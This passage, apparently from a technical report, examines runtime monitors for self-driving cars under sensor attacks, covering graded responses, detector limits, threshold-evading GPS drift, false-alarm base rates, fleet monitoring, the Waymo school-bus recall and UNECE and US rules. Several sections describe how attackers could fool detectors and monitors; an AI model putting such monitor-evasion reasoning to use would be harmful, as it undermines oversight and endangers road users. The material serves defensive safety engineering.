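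Miao and colleagues tested the method on 54 simulated drives behind another car, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Without correction, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 drives in fog and rain. With correction, it completed 33 of them safely (73%) and took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. They attribute the 12 failures to cases where the true state was not among the possibilities considered. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering controller and none involved the best one, so the choice of controller also seems to matter.

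Weather caused these errors, not an attacker. An attacker could create a reading that the network never learned to link to the true state, such as an empty lidar image when a pedestrian is ahead. The method is also designed to err towards caution, so the car will treat a ghost wall as real whenever a wall is among the possibilities.

### Slowing down and asking for help

Slowing down is useful because a slower car needs less warning. If engineers know how far the remaining sensors can be trusted, they can use the speed formula from Perception Simplex to calculate how much the car should slow down. If that distance falls to 10 metres, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay can travel at up to 39 km/h and still stop in time.

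Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a system called RAIL that adjusts its response to the level of risk. It calculates three warning signs, each between 0 and 1:

- *r*₁, how much the car's actual path differs from the planned one
- *r*₂, how soon the car might collide with something
- *r*₃, how unusual the lidar data look

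It combines them into a risk score:

1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃).

If the values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.53. RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. It chooses between measures such as limiting speed, adding braking or restricting steering, and blends the chosen measure with the driving software's command. If the command is to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safety measure is to brake at 3 m/s², an equal blend makes the car brake at 1 m/s². The safety measure gets more weight as the risk rises, and a person can override the system at any time.

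The researchers tested RAIL in a driving simulator by adding a phantom obstacle four metres ahead of the car for five seconds at a time. In 11% of the attacked drives with RAIL, the car crashed or left the road soon after the phantom, compared with 20% for the best of three other systems. A person had to take over in 3%, compared with 17% for that system. RAIL also completed slightly more drives, 80% against 77%.

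Too much caution made RAIL perform worse. Its training includes a small penalty for intervening. When the team removed the penalty, the average speed in drives without an attack fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and the share of drives completed fell from 85% to 74%.

The car can also request help from a person. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, a remote operator receives the car's camera and lidar data when the onboard system can't resolve a problem. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it. The car takes back responsibility only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

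A person probably needs at least a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in five seconds. Remote help therefore works best for a car that has already slowed down or stopped. If the lidar shows a wall across a road that looks empty on camera, a remote operator could reasonably let the car continue. But if an attack hides a pedestrian without setting off an alarm, nothing would prompt the car to contact an operator.

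If none of these responses is enough, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. Where it should stop depends on what it can still sense. Stopping in its lane requires little more than working brakes, but leaves the car in the way of traffic. Pulling over is usually safer for the passengers, but the car has to find the edge of the road and check for cyclists and other vehicles, possibly without the sensor it would normally use.

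### When the attacker wants the car to stop

Stopping is not always safe. Someone who wants to rob the passengers, block a junction or cause a collision from behind may only need the car to stop. If the monitor stops the car at every alarm, this attacker has another way to stop it, and probably an easier one than faking a wall. Setting off an alarm may only require data that look wrong, whereas faking a wall requires precise control of the false lidar points.

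An attacker can exploit the other responses too. The examples in the table are inferred from how each response works, not taken from reported attacks.

| Response | What it requires | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the sensor | Other sensors that work in the current conditions | Jam the lidar at night so that the car relies on its cameras |
| Estimate the reading | A correct starting point | Keep interfering until the estimate is too inaccurate to use |
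| Slow down | A known distance over which sensing is reliable | Hold up traffic, or make the car easier to catch |
| Ask a remote operator | A data connection and enough time | Set off alarms in many cars at once so that people wait longer for help |
| Seek a minimal risk condition | A safe place to stop | Keep the car and its passengers in one place |

Measures of success can fail to capture this problem. Wasif and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car crashed or left the road, so a car that waited safely behind a phantom counted as having resisted the attack. A long wait would have affected their results only if it made the car run out of time to finish the drive.

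A graded response makes it harder for an attacker to force a stop because the car can collect more evidence before braking hard. Suppose the lidar reports an obstacle 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), but the camera doesn't. With hard braking at 7.5 m/s², the car could stop in 15 metres, ignoring delays. If it first brakes gently at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, it will travel about 20 metres and slow to 12 metres per second. It will then be about 30 metres from the reported obstacle, and hard braking could still stop it in less than 10 metres.

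In those 1.5 seconds, the lidar can skip pulses at random to test the echo, and the camera can take more frames to look for a real object. If the obstacle is false, the car has lost only a little speed and a driver behind has had to brake only gently. If the evidence is still unclear, the car can keep slowing down, but it must brake hard while the backup can still stop it in time. The switching rule in Simplex therefore also determines how long the car can investigate.

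This works less well against a phantom at close range. If the obstacle in the example first appeared 20 metres away, the car, at its current speed, would have only a third of a second before it had to brake hard. Varying a lidar's pulse timing makes it harder for an attacker to place a convincing phantom that close, so better sensors also give the car more time to respond.

An attacker who keeps up the interference may still force the car to stop, so the car needs a way to start again that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. It could, for example, creep forward at 5 km/h, slow enough to stop within half a metre, while using its ultrasonic parking sensors to check for real obstacles. Those sensors would need their own checks, since Yan and colleagues made a Tesla ignore obstacles by jamming its ultrasonic sensors.

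## What do runtime checks miss?

A car can respond only to interference that one of its checks detects. Attackers design some attacks to get past a check, while others get past because each error is tiny or because most of the sensors give false readings at once. A monitor can also raise the alarm too late, or raise so many false alarms that nobody believes the real one. It never raises an alarm for a harm that no rule covers.

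### Attackers who know how the detector works

Many detectors look for adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but that a neural network misclassifies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that detection is much harder than researchers had thought. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker had not taken the detector into account.

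Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely related. His theorem is about a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust for an image *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is right about every altered image within *ε*/2 of *x*:

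1. Give the altered image to the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all the images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is within *ε*/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts *x*. The label is always correct, because any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from *x*, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. So a detector robust to any change of up to 8 steps in pixel brightness would yield a classifier robust to any change of up to 4.

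Nobody could run this search in a car, because there are far too many images to try, but the theorem is still useful for testing whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr argues that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. A claim to have a detector robust at *ε* should therefore be as surprising as a claim to have a classifier robust at *ε*/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attack at a given distance, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

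The theorem also works in reverse, since a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 yields an equally impractical detector that is robust at *ε*. Letting a system reject images therefore roughly doubles the change it can withstand, which helps but does not solve the problem.

Later theory suggests that extra computation can sometimes help the defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed published model. Their proof covers specially constructed tasks with many valid answers, so it does not contradict Tramèr's result on classification.

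Detectors have mostly done poorly in recent tests against attackers who know how they work. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), an attacker with full knowledge of an image detector searched for changes that would both fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector alone was only 21% to 23% accurate under this attack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against patches that hide people from detection software. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the software finds most of the people and reports few who aren't there. With no defence, the patches reduced the average score to 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. But many of the defences failed against patches designed specifically to get past them.

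One defence that held up, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 20 metres per second would travel 600 metres. PAD may also be less resistant than it seems. Zheng's team attribute its resistance partly to a complex model inside PAD that makes the attacker's search difficult, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that a defence can look robust just because the attacker's search failed.

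Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, resisted for a better reason. They look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But they gave less protection to begin with, scoring 57 and 59. Most defences hardly improved the score against natural-looking patches, but these patches also did less damage. With no defence, they left the score at 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three more conspicuous kinds.

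Tramèr's theorem does not rule out a good defence against patches. It applies only to measures of distance in which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, and he notes that the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't qualify. The theorem is also less of an obstacle when the attacker cannot alter part of the input. If the lidar data may be false but the camera image is genuine, a robust classifier is quite plausible because it can rely on the camera.

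Physical constraints also favour the defender. An attacker with a laser or a loudspeaker has to hit a moving sensor through the air, usually without seeing what it recorded, while an attacker working on a computer can adjust every pixel and check the result. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading their camera detector would require very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible, but they did not test it. PercepGuard's high detection rate against attackers who knew how it worked is better evidence.

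An attacker can also exploit the car's own motion. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that a car sees from a changing angle as it drives. The estimated position of the camouflaged object shifts smoothly from frame to frame, so a check for sudden jumps would find none. In one case study, the car braked unnecessarily. According to the paper, sensor fusion and consistency checks would probably reduce this weakness but not remove it.

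### Errors that stay below the threshold

Every detector of false readings has to tolerate some noise, and an attacker can hide within that tolerance. Suppose a simple tracker estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. Ten times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the car's position from the wheel and inertial sensors.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the satellite position to get the residual.
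3. If the residual is more than 0.5 metres in either direction, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it moves its estimate a fifth of the way from the prediction towards the satellite position.

Suppose the wheel and inertial sensors are accurate, and an attacker always places the false satellite position 0.4 metres to the left of the tracker's prediction. Each update then moves the estimate another 0.08 metres away from the true position.

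| Update | Error in satellite position (m) | Residual (m) | Error in estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 2.32 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

The residual never reaches the threshold, but after two and a half seconds the estimate is wrong by two metres. If the attacker had kept the satellite position 0.4 metres from the truth, the estimate would have settled there. The error keeps growing because the tracker makes each new prediction from an estimate that the attacker has already moved.

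A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up residuals after subtracting an allowance *b* for noise, would catch this drift if *b* were well below 0.4 metres. A patient attacker could still cause a slower one. To keep the running total from exceeding a threshold *T*, the residuals over *n* updates can add up to at most *nb* + *T*. If the tracker accepts a share *K* of each residual, the estimate can drift by at most

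*K*(*nb* + *T*).

In this example *K* is 0.2. With *b* = 0.1 and *T* = 0.5, the drift after 25 updates can be at most 0.6 metres instead of 2, and the attacker needs 9.5 seconds to reach 2 metres. The detector limits the damage, but the maximum drift still grows for as long as the attack continues. A smaller *b* would slow the drift further, but if *b* is too small, ordinary noise will set off the alarm.

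An independent measurement can limit how far the error grows. If a camera used the lane markings to correct the estimate every five seconds, the error would not exceed 1.1 metres, as long as the camera's measurements were correct.

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) studied gradual drift using recordings of real driving in the San Francisco Bay Area. The team's monitor predicts the car's movement from its speed and heading, then compares this with the movement reported by the satellite receiver. In clean data the two never differed by more than 1.79 metres, so the team made that the fixed threshold. They then altered the recordings by adding 1.41 metres to the position at each of 101 steps. No single step exceeded the threshold, but together the steps moved the car's apparent position by about 141 metres.

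Their remedy is a threshold that adapts to the data. The monitor keeps a running average of the difference and its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and raises an alarm when a new difference is more than five standard deviations from the average. The team report that it detected all the false readings in 25 simulated attacks and raised no alarm for 99.18% of the clean readings. They also report an overall accuracy of 98.38%, but overall accuracy cannot be lower than both of the rates it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

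The simulated drift was also rather crude. If the steps were a tenth of a second apart, as the team's sampling suggests, the false position moved at about 14 metres per second. An attacker who knew the rule could keep every step within five standard deviations, but the team did not test that.

Small errors can also grow after they leave the sensor. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacked car uses detections shared by other vehicles, one of which sends false data. Shifting a reported car by half a metre per frame caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which the prediction software increased to three to five metres. A monitor called CAD detected only 5% to 13% of these attacks, compared with 14% to 73% of attacks aimed only at perception, because the false position stayed within the space that the real car had occupied. Another monitor, PoseGuard, did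 much better, so the small shifts left detectable traces.

### When too many sensors are false

The lane-marking correction works only if the attacker has not also deceived the camera. Ignoring noise, control theory gives an exact limit on how many false sensors a car can tolerate when working out its state, which is whatever it needs to know, such as its position and speed. The state is observable if the sensor readings over time fit only one state. The car can work out its true state despite any *q* false sensors only if the state remains observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed.

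The factor of two arises because two different attacks can produce the same readings. Suppose states A and B give identical readings on all but 2*q* sensors, which we divide into two halves of *q*. An attacker can make the first half give its state-B readings when the car is in A, or make the second half give its state-A readings when the car is in B. Every sensor's reading is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from the readings which state the car is in.

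This ambiguity cannot arise if the car's state remains observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed. If two explanations each discard at most *q* sensors, all but at most 2*q* sensors remain in both. The readings from those sensors fit only one state, so both explanations give the same state.

Suppose a car has three ways of measuring its distance from the lane centre, and is really in the centre.

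| Situation | Camera and map (m) | Lidar and map (m) | Satellite receiver (m) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (right) |
| Satellite false | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 (right) |
| Satellite and lidar false | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 (wrong) |

The condition holds with one false sensor, because any one of the three is enough to determine the car's position without the other two. It fails with two false sensors. The car would record exactly the readings in the last row if it were two metres off-centre with a faulty camera. It would need five position sensors to correct two false ones.

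Detecting that something is wrong is easier, because the state only needs to remain observable after any *q* sensors are removed. With three position sensors, the readings disagree whenever one or two are false, so the car can detect a problem but cannot determine how many sensors are false or which ones. If all three give the same false position, the car cannot detect the problem.

The number of sensors can be misleading, because the sensors also have to measure the right thing. Suppose a car has a satellite receiver, a camera that measures its place in the lane, and five speed sensors. Without the receiver and the camera, the speed sensors show how far the car has moved but not where it started. So even with seven sensors, the car cannot correct a single false position reading.

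Deceiving several sensors consistently is generally considered much harder than deceiving one, and researchers have rarely tried it. Khan, Islam and Hasan combined infrared light with lidar spoofing to create phantom objects, but only in a digital simulation. They also describe earlier attacks in which a single object interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. In the "frustum" attacks they describe, false lidar data stay consistent with the camera image. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so lidar points at the wrong distance can still line up with a real car in the image. The attacker therefore needs to deceive only the lidar to pass a check that compares the two sensors.

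### Weaknesses that the monitor shares

The camera and the lidar in the table above depend on the same map. If the map is out of date, both can produce false readings that agree. A monitor can likewise share a weakness with the software it checks, for instance by using the same camera, power supply or clock.

Sharing a sensor between the perception software and its monitor can undo much of the monitor's benefit. Suppose an attack fools the perception software in 10% of attempts and the monitor in 10%. If the failures are independent, the attack fools both in 1% of attempts. But if a shared camera accounts for half of each failure rate, the attack fools both in about 5.3%. Engineers who tested each component separately would miss this, because each would still fail in 10% of attempts.

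Runtime checks can miss errors in the timing of sensor data. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that makes the car combine sensor data from different moments, for example by replaying an old lidar scan. The attacker has to delay or relabel data, which presumably requires access to the car's software or network, so the attack isn't contactless. By the same reasoning, PercepGuard would miss a plausible replay because it checks whether an object moves like its label, not whether the data are current. PhyScout, which compares other sensors with the camera, would miss timestamp changes small enough for the car's synchronisation software to accept.

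Sensor fusion can create a shared weakness. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that the sensors all come to depend on the software that reconciles them, and an attacker can target that software. Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of the following is a complete defence against interference with sensor hardware: combining sensors, continuously correcting the controls from feedback, or using intelligent perception software.

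Engineers can remove many of these dependencies by giving the monitor its own sensor, clock and power supply, though this costs more. But the monitor still observes the same world as the system it checks, so adding a second camera doesn't protect against a printed command that both cameras can see.

### Alarms that come too late

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to raise the alarm, the car travels 10 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). A test that ignored timing would still count the alarm as a successful detection.

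Most of the delay in detecting an attack usually comes from waiting for enough evidence to be confident. Waiting for several bad frames in a row prevents false alarms but gives an attack more time to work. Computing often adds little. AD², the camera detector by Sahu and colleagues, took 0.16 milliseconds for each set of images on a graphics processor, and NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image.

A monitor that waits for three bad frames in a row can miss an attack altogether. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, altering one frame in 11 was enough to cause collisions or traffic violations. The monitor would never raise an alarm during such an attack, because ten clean frames would follow every bad one. A rule that counts bad frames over a longer period would catch the pattern, but only after the second bad frame, about half a second after the first.

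Driving cautiously can also give the car more time. Interfuser, one of the two driving systems in those single-route tests, has a safety controller that restricts its actions. With one frame in 11 blurred, it scored 70 out of 100, while the system without such a controller scored 36. But Interfuser also drove slowly and made unnecessary stops, and even with no attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

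### One real alarm among thousands

Suppose a company has 3,000 self-driving cars that each drive 10 hours a day, for a total of 10.95 million hours a year. If the monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the company will get 10,950 false alarms a year, or 30 a day. If the monitor also detects the year's one real attack, 1 in 10,951 alarms will be real, or less than 0.01%.

One false alarm per 1,000 hours would be very good, because a monitor that produces 20 verdicts a second produces 72 million in that time. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one per 10.95 million hours. By the formula used earlier for accident-free miles, confirming that rate would take about 33 million hours without a false alarm, or three years of driving by the entire fleet.

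A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it wrongly confirms one in 100, about 110 a year remain. However, if each check independently detects 90% of attacks, both will detect only 81%. The two checks may also be wrong for the same reason, such as heavy rain.

It may not matter that most alarms are false, since each car in this example has a false alarm only once every 100 days. If the car responds by braking gently for a second or two while it collects more evidence, passengers may hardly notice. But if it responds with an emergency stop, the fleet will make 30 needless stops a day, some with a lorry close behind. If the monitor could prevent one serious crash a year, the company would have to weigh that crash against the harm from 10,950 unnecessary responses. Some of the "false" alarms may also reveal a dirty or failing sensor, which is useful to know even if nobody attacked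 the car.

The number of attacks can also change quickly. If someone published an easy method and attacks rose to 1,000 a year, about 8% of the alarms would be real, even with the same monitor. A company that had learned to ignore its alarms would then miss more real attacks.

### Harms that nobody wrote a rule against

Even a monitor with no false alarms and no delay would check only the properties engineers gave it. A car that stops on a level crossing may be within the speed limit, in its lane and far from every other vehicle. Unless someone has written a rule about where the car may stop, the monitor will not raise an alarm.

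A rule can also measure something close to the harm instead of the harm itself. Some earlier studies, for example, judged defences by how accurately they located the patch. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, gave the best protection. In tests with printed patches, PAD found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches too, so the detection software still failed to detect people correctly. A monitor that checked only whether PAD had removed the patch would have reported success.

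Missing rules are easy to add once someone knows about them. A rule that no lidar scan may be more than a fifth of a second old would catch many replays, as long as the monitor had a trustworthy clock. Engineers can also look for missing rules before an accident by listing the harms that matter and asking which rule would detect each one, but they cannot prove that the list is complete. Some harms are also hard to turn into a rule that a monitor can decide, like the earlier examples that no finite drive could settle. A rule against one harm can also cause another. For example, a monitor that stops the car whenever it is in doubt makes it easier for someone to stop the car deliberately.

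### Which limits can engineering reduce?

The table ranks the limits by how much they can be reduced, from most to least. The order is a judgement based on the arguments above, and the middle rows could reasonably change places.

| Limit | What engineers can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Use faster checks, drive more slowly, keep larger gaps | The time needed to collect evidence and to brake |
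| Shared weaknesses | Give the monitor its own sensor, clock and power supply | Both still observe the same scene |
| Too many false sensors | Add sensors that measure the same quantity in different ways | An attacker who deceives enough of them |
| Errors below the threshold | Reduce noise and correct the estimate more often | A drift small enough to pass as noise |
| False alarms about rare attacks | Combine checks and make the first response mild | Most alarms stay false while attacks are rare |
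| Attackers who know the detector | Check properties that the attack needs in order to work | Attacks that nobody has tried against it |
| Missing rules | Study harms and near misses, then add rules | Harms that nobody has thought of |

Engineers can calculate what the monitor will miss for most of the upper rows. They know how far a car travels in half a second, how many false position sensors it can correct and how quickly an undetected drift can grow, so they can set a speed or a following distance that allows for these gaps. They can't calculate this for the last two rows, because a failed attack shows only that one attacker failed, and they can't tell from a list of rules what it leaves out.

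## Who keeps checking a fleet after it is on the road?

Engineers usually discover a missing rule after something has gone wrong on the road. A car cannot write the new rule, so the company that runs the fleet and the authorities that oversee it have to. Their checks take weeks or months rather than the milliseconds a monitor in the car takes, but they can compare thousands of cars and change the software in all of them.

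### From a logged anomaly to a software update

A company can organise this work around a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Suppose a robotaxi company's safety case claims that false lidar readings cause hard braking at most once every 100,000 kilometres. In this invented example, the company finds out that the claim is wrong:

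1. A car brakes hard for an obstacle that its lidar reports and its cameras do not. It saves the sensor data from the surrounding minute.
2. Engineers replay the data and find no obstacle. They search the fleet's records and find 11 similar stops in the last 600,000 kilometres, most of them near one junction.
3. Twelve stops in 600,000 kilometres is one every 50,000, twice the claimed rate. The engineers correct the safety case, add the new hazard and keep the cars away from the junction for now.
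4. They change the software so that the car brakes gently at first when only the lidar reports an obstacle. They test the new version on the 12 recordings and on recordings of real obstacles, then on a few cars, and finally send it to the whole fleet.
5. They reopen the junction to the cars and count the hard stops over the next 600,000 kilometres. If the update had no effect, there should be about 12.

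The final count is harder to interpret if someone caused the stops deliberately. A fall from 12 stops to two would be good evidence that the update works if the false readings came from a shiny building. But if a person with a laser caused them, the count may have fallen because that person left, and the company would have to repeat the interference on a private road to learn whether the update works.

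The monitoring system by Aslam and colleagues automates the start of this loop. When a monitor raises a flag, the car records the raw sensor data and the conflicting results from its neural networks. Engineers can use the recordings to find the fault and retrain the networks.

### Estimating failure rates from the road

Continuous safety assurance means keeping a safety case valid throughout a system's life by monitoring the system's behavior, looking for gaps in the argument and updating it. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a method for one part of this, estimating how often a machine-learning component fails.

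A single failure rate for all driving can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. CUBICS therefore divides driving into situations, such as fog at dawn, and counts successes (*r*) and failures (*s*) separately in each. The estimated chance of success in a situation is

*E* = (*r* + *aW*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

Here *a* is the chance of success the engineers assume before they have data, and *W* is how many observations that assumption counts for. Herd and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2. The method also includes a measure of uncertainty, *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), which is 1 with no data and falls towards zero as observations accumulate.

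They tried this on an object detector they had trained on a large public collection of driving images. The table shows how well it detected people in images it had not trained on.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
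| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure looks precise, but it is almost no help in judging what happens in fog, where there were only 22 observations. A company could keep its cars off foggy roads or collect more data before deciding. CUBICS can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gave the same 65.3% but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, partly because there was so little data on the rarer situations.

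The car can't always identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain and the detector then misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

The method has practical limits too. Missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian counts the same as missing a nearby one in full view. Old observations count as much as new ones, so after a software update the estimate would still depend heavily on the previous version. The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so 12 conditions give 4,096.

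A larger difficulty is that a fleet on the road has no labelled images to check against. Herd and colleagues did, so they knew when the detector had missed someone. A fleet needs some other check to decide whether each detection succeeded, and an attacker may be able to fool that check too.

### Attacks that leave no alarm

Suppose a company counts every encounter with a pedestrian as a success unless a monitor raises an alarm. In one situation it has recorded 95 successes and five failures, so its estimated success rate there is 94.1%. Someone then hides a pedestrian from the car ten times without setting off the monitor. The company counts these ten failures as successes, and its estimate rises to 94.6%. If it had known about them, the estimate would have fallen to 85.7%.

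Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover adversarial conditions that nobody anticipated. More driving would not help, because attacks that go unnoticed on the road do not show up in the statistics either.

An engineer who later suspected an attack might find little to examine, because a car produces too much data to keep all of it. Aslam and colleagues cite a figure of more than 426 gigabytes per kilometre for Waymo's cars at 24 km/h, or about 10 terabytes an hour. If the car saves raw data only when a monitor raises a flag, an attack that raises no flag leaves at most a summary, such as a list of detected objects and a record of braking. The engineer couldn't tell from that list whether an obstacle was false or whether the attack had hidden a pedestrian.

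A company can reduce this problem by saving raw data after every hard stop, whatever the monitors report, and by keeping random samples of ordinary driving. It can also compare data from different cars. Suppose unexplained hard braking normally happens once every 10,000 kilometres, and the fleet passes a certain 100-metre stretch of road 1,000 times in a month. That is 100 kilometres of driving, so the company should expect 0.01 such stops there. Three would be well worth investigating, even if each looked unremarkable on its own, though the cause might be a fence or a reflective window rather than interference.

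Comparing cars with each other works best against interference that stays in one place and makes cars brake. It would probably miss someone who hid a pedestrian from one car, once, unless the car hit the pedestrian.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

A fault in Waymo's software shows how the loop can go wrong even without an attacker. In the autumn of 2025, some of its robotaxis stopped for school buses but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify the waiting car as being in the bus's way and needing to move.

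Waymo said that the cars' sensors had kept working, so a monitor for false sensor data would have found nothing wrong. Much of the public evidence came from outside the cars. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a television station showed one incident in September, and that a media report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Its buses carry cameras, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

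Waymo updated the software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. In December Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The investigation includes incidents on 12 and 14 January, whose cause the NTSB had not determined when it published its preliminary findings. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another incident on 25 March. Later in 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had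 happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The weak point was measuring the update's effect. Austin had nineteen violations between the start of the school year and early December, a little more than one a week. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of three school weeks without a violation would have been less than 5%. A few weeks of the district's camera footage could therefore have shown whether the update had solved the problem. The quiet period since March is much longer, so it is better evidence that later changes worked, although it includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

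Most of the thousands of stop-arm violations Austin recorded that school year involved human drivers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. The robotaxi violations are still useful evidence about fleet monitoring because the buses' cameras gave investigators a record independent of the cars. A laser attack on a lidar would rarely leave such a record, since the light is usually invisible to people.

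### What the law requires after approval

In most of Europe and in Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. Much of this system is based on regulations agreed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and three of them affect what happens after approval.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system that continues after the cars are sold. Manufacturers must monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond to them, check that existing protections still work, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The cars must also provide data that help investigators analyse an attack.

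UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to assess whether a software update affects safety or any feature that the authority approved before sending it out. If the update changes an approved feature enough, the manufacturer must first get a new or extended approval. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering, keep records of which software each vehicle type uses, and make sure that a failed update leaves the car in a safe state.

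The regulation on automated driving is newer, and its status is easy to misread. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two legal versions, because countries belong to different treaties:

- A global technical regulation, for countries including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is then expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, or explain why it cannot.
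- A UN regulation for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to those countries on 30 July. It will be adopted, and take effect, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore remains a draft until at least the end of January 2027.

Both versions depend more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to improve their hazard analysis. This would make most of the loop described earlier a legal duty. Cars must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, which can help only with the events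 it captures.

#### United States

NHTSA's main source of routine information is an order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the current version. For a car that was driving itself within 30 seconds of the crash, the company has five days to report:

- a death, or an injury that sends someone to hospital
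- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle that has to be towed away
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if they cause property damage and meet further conditions, such as expected damage of more than $1,000. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems.

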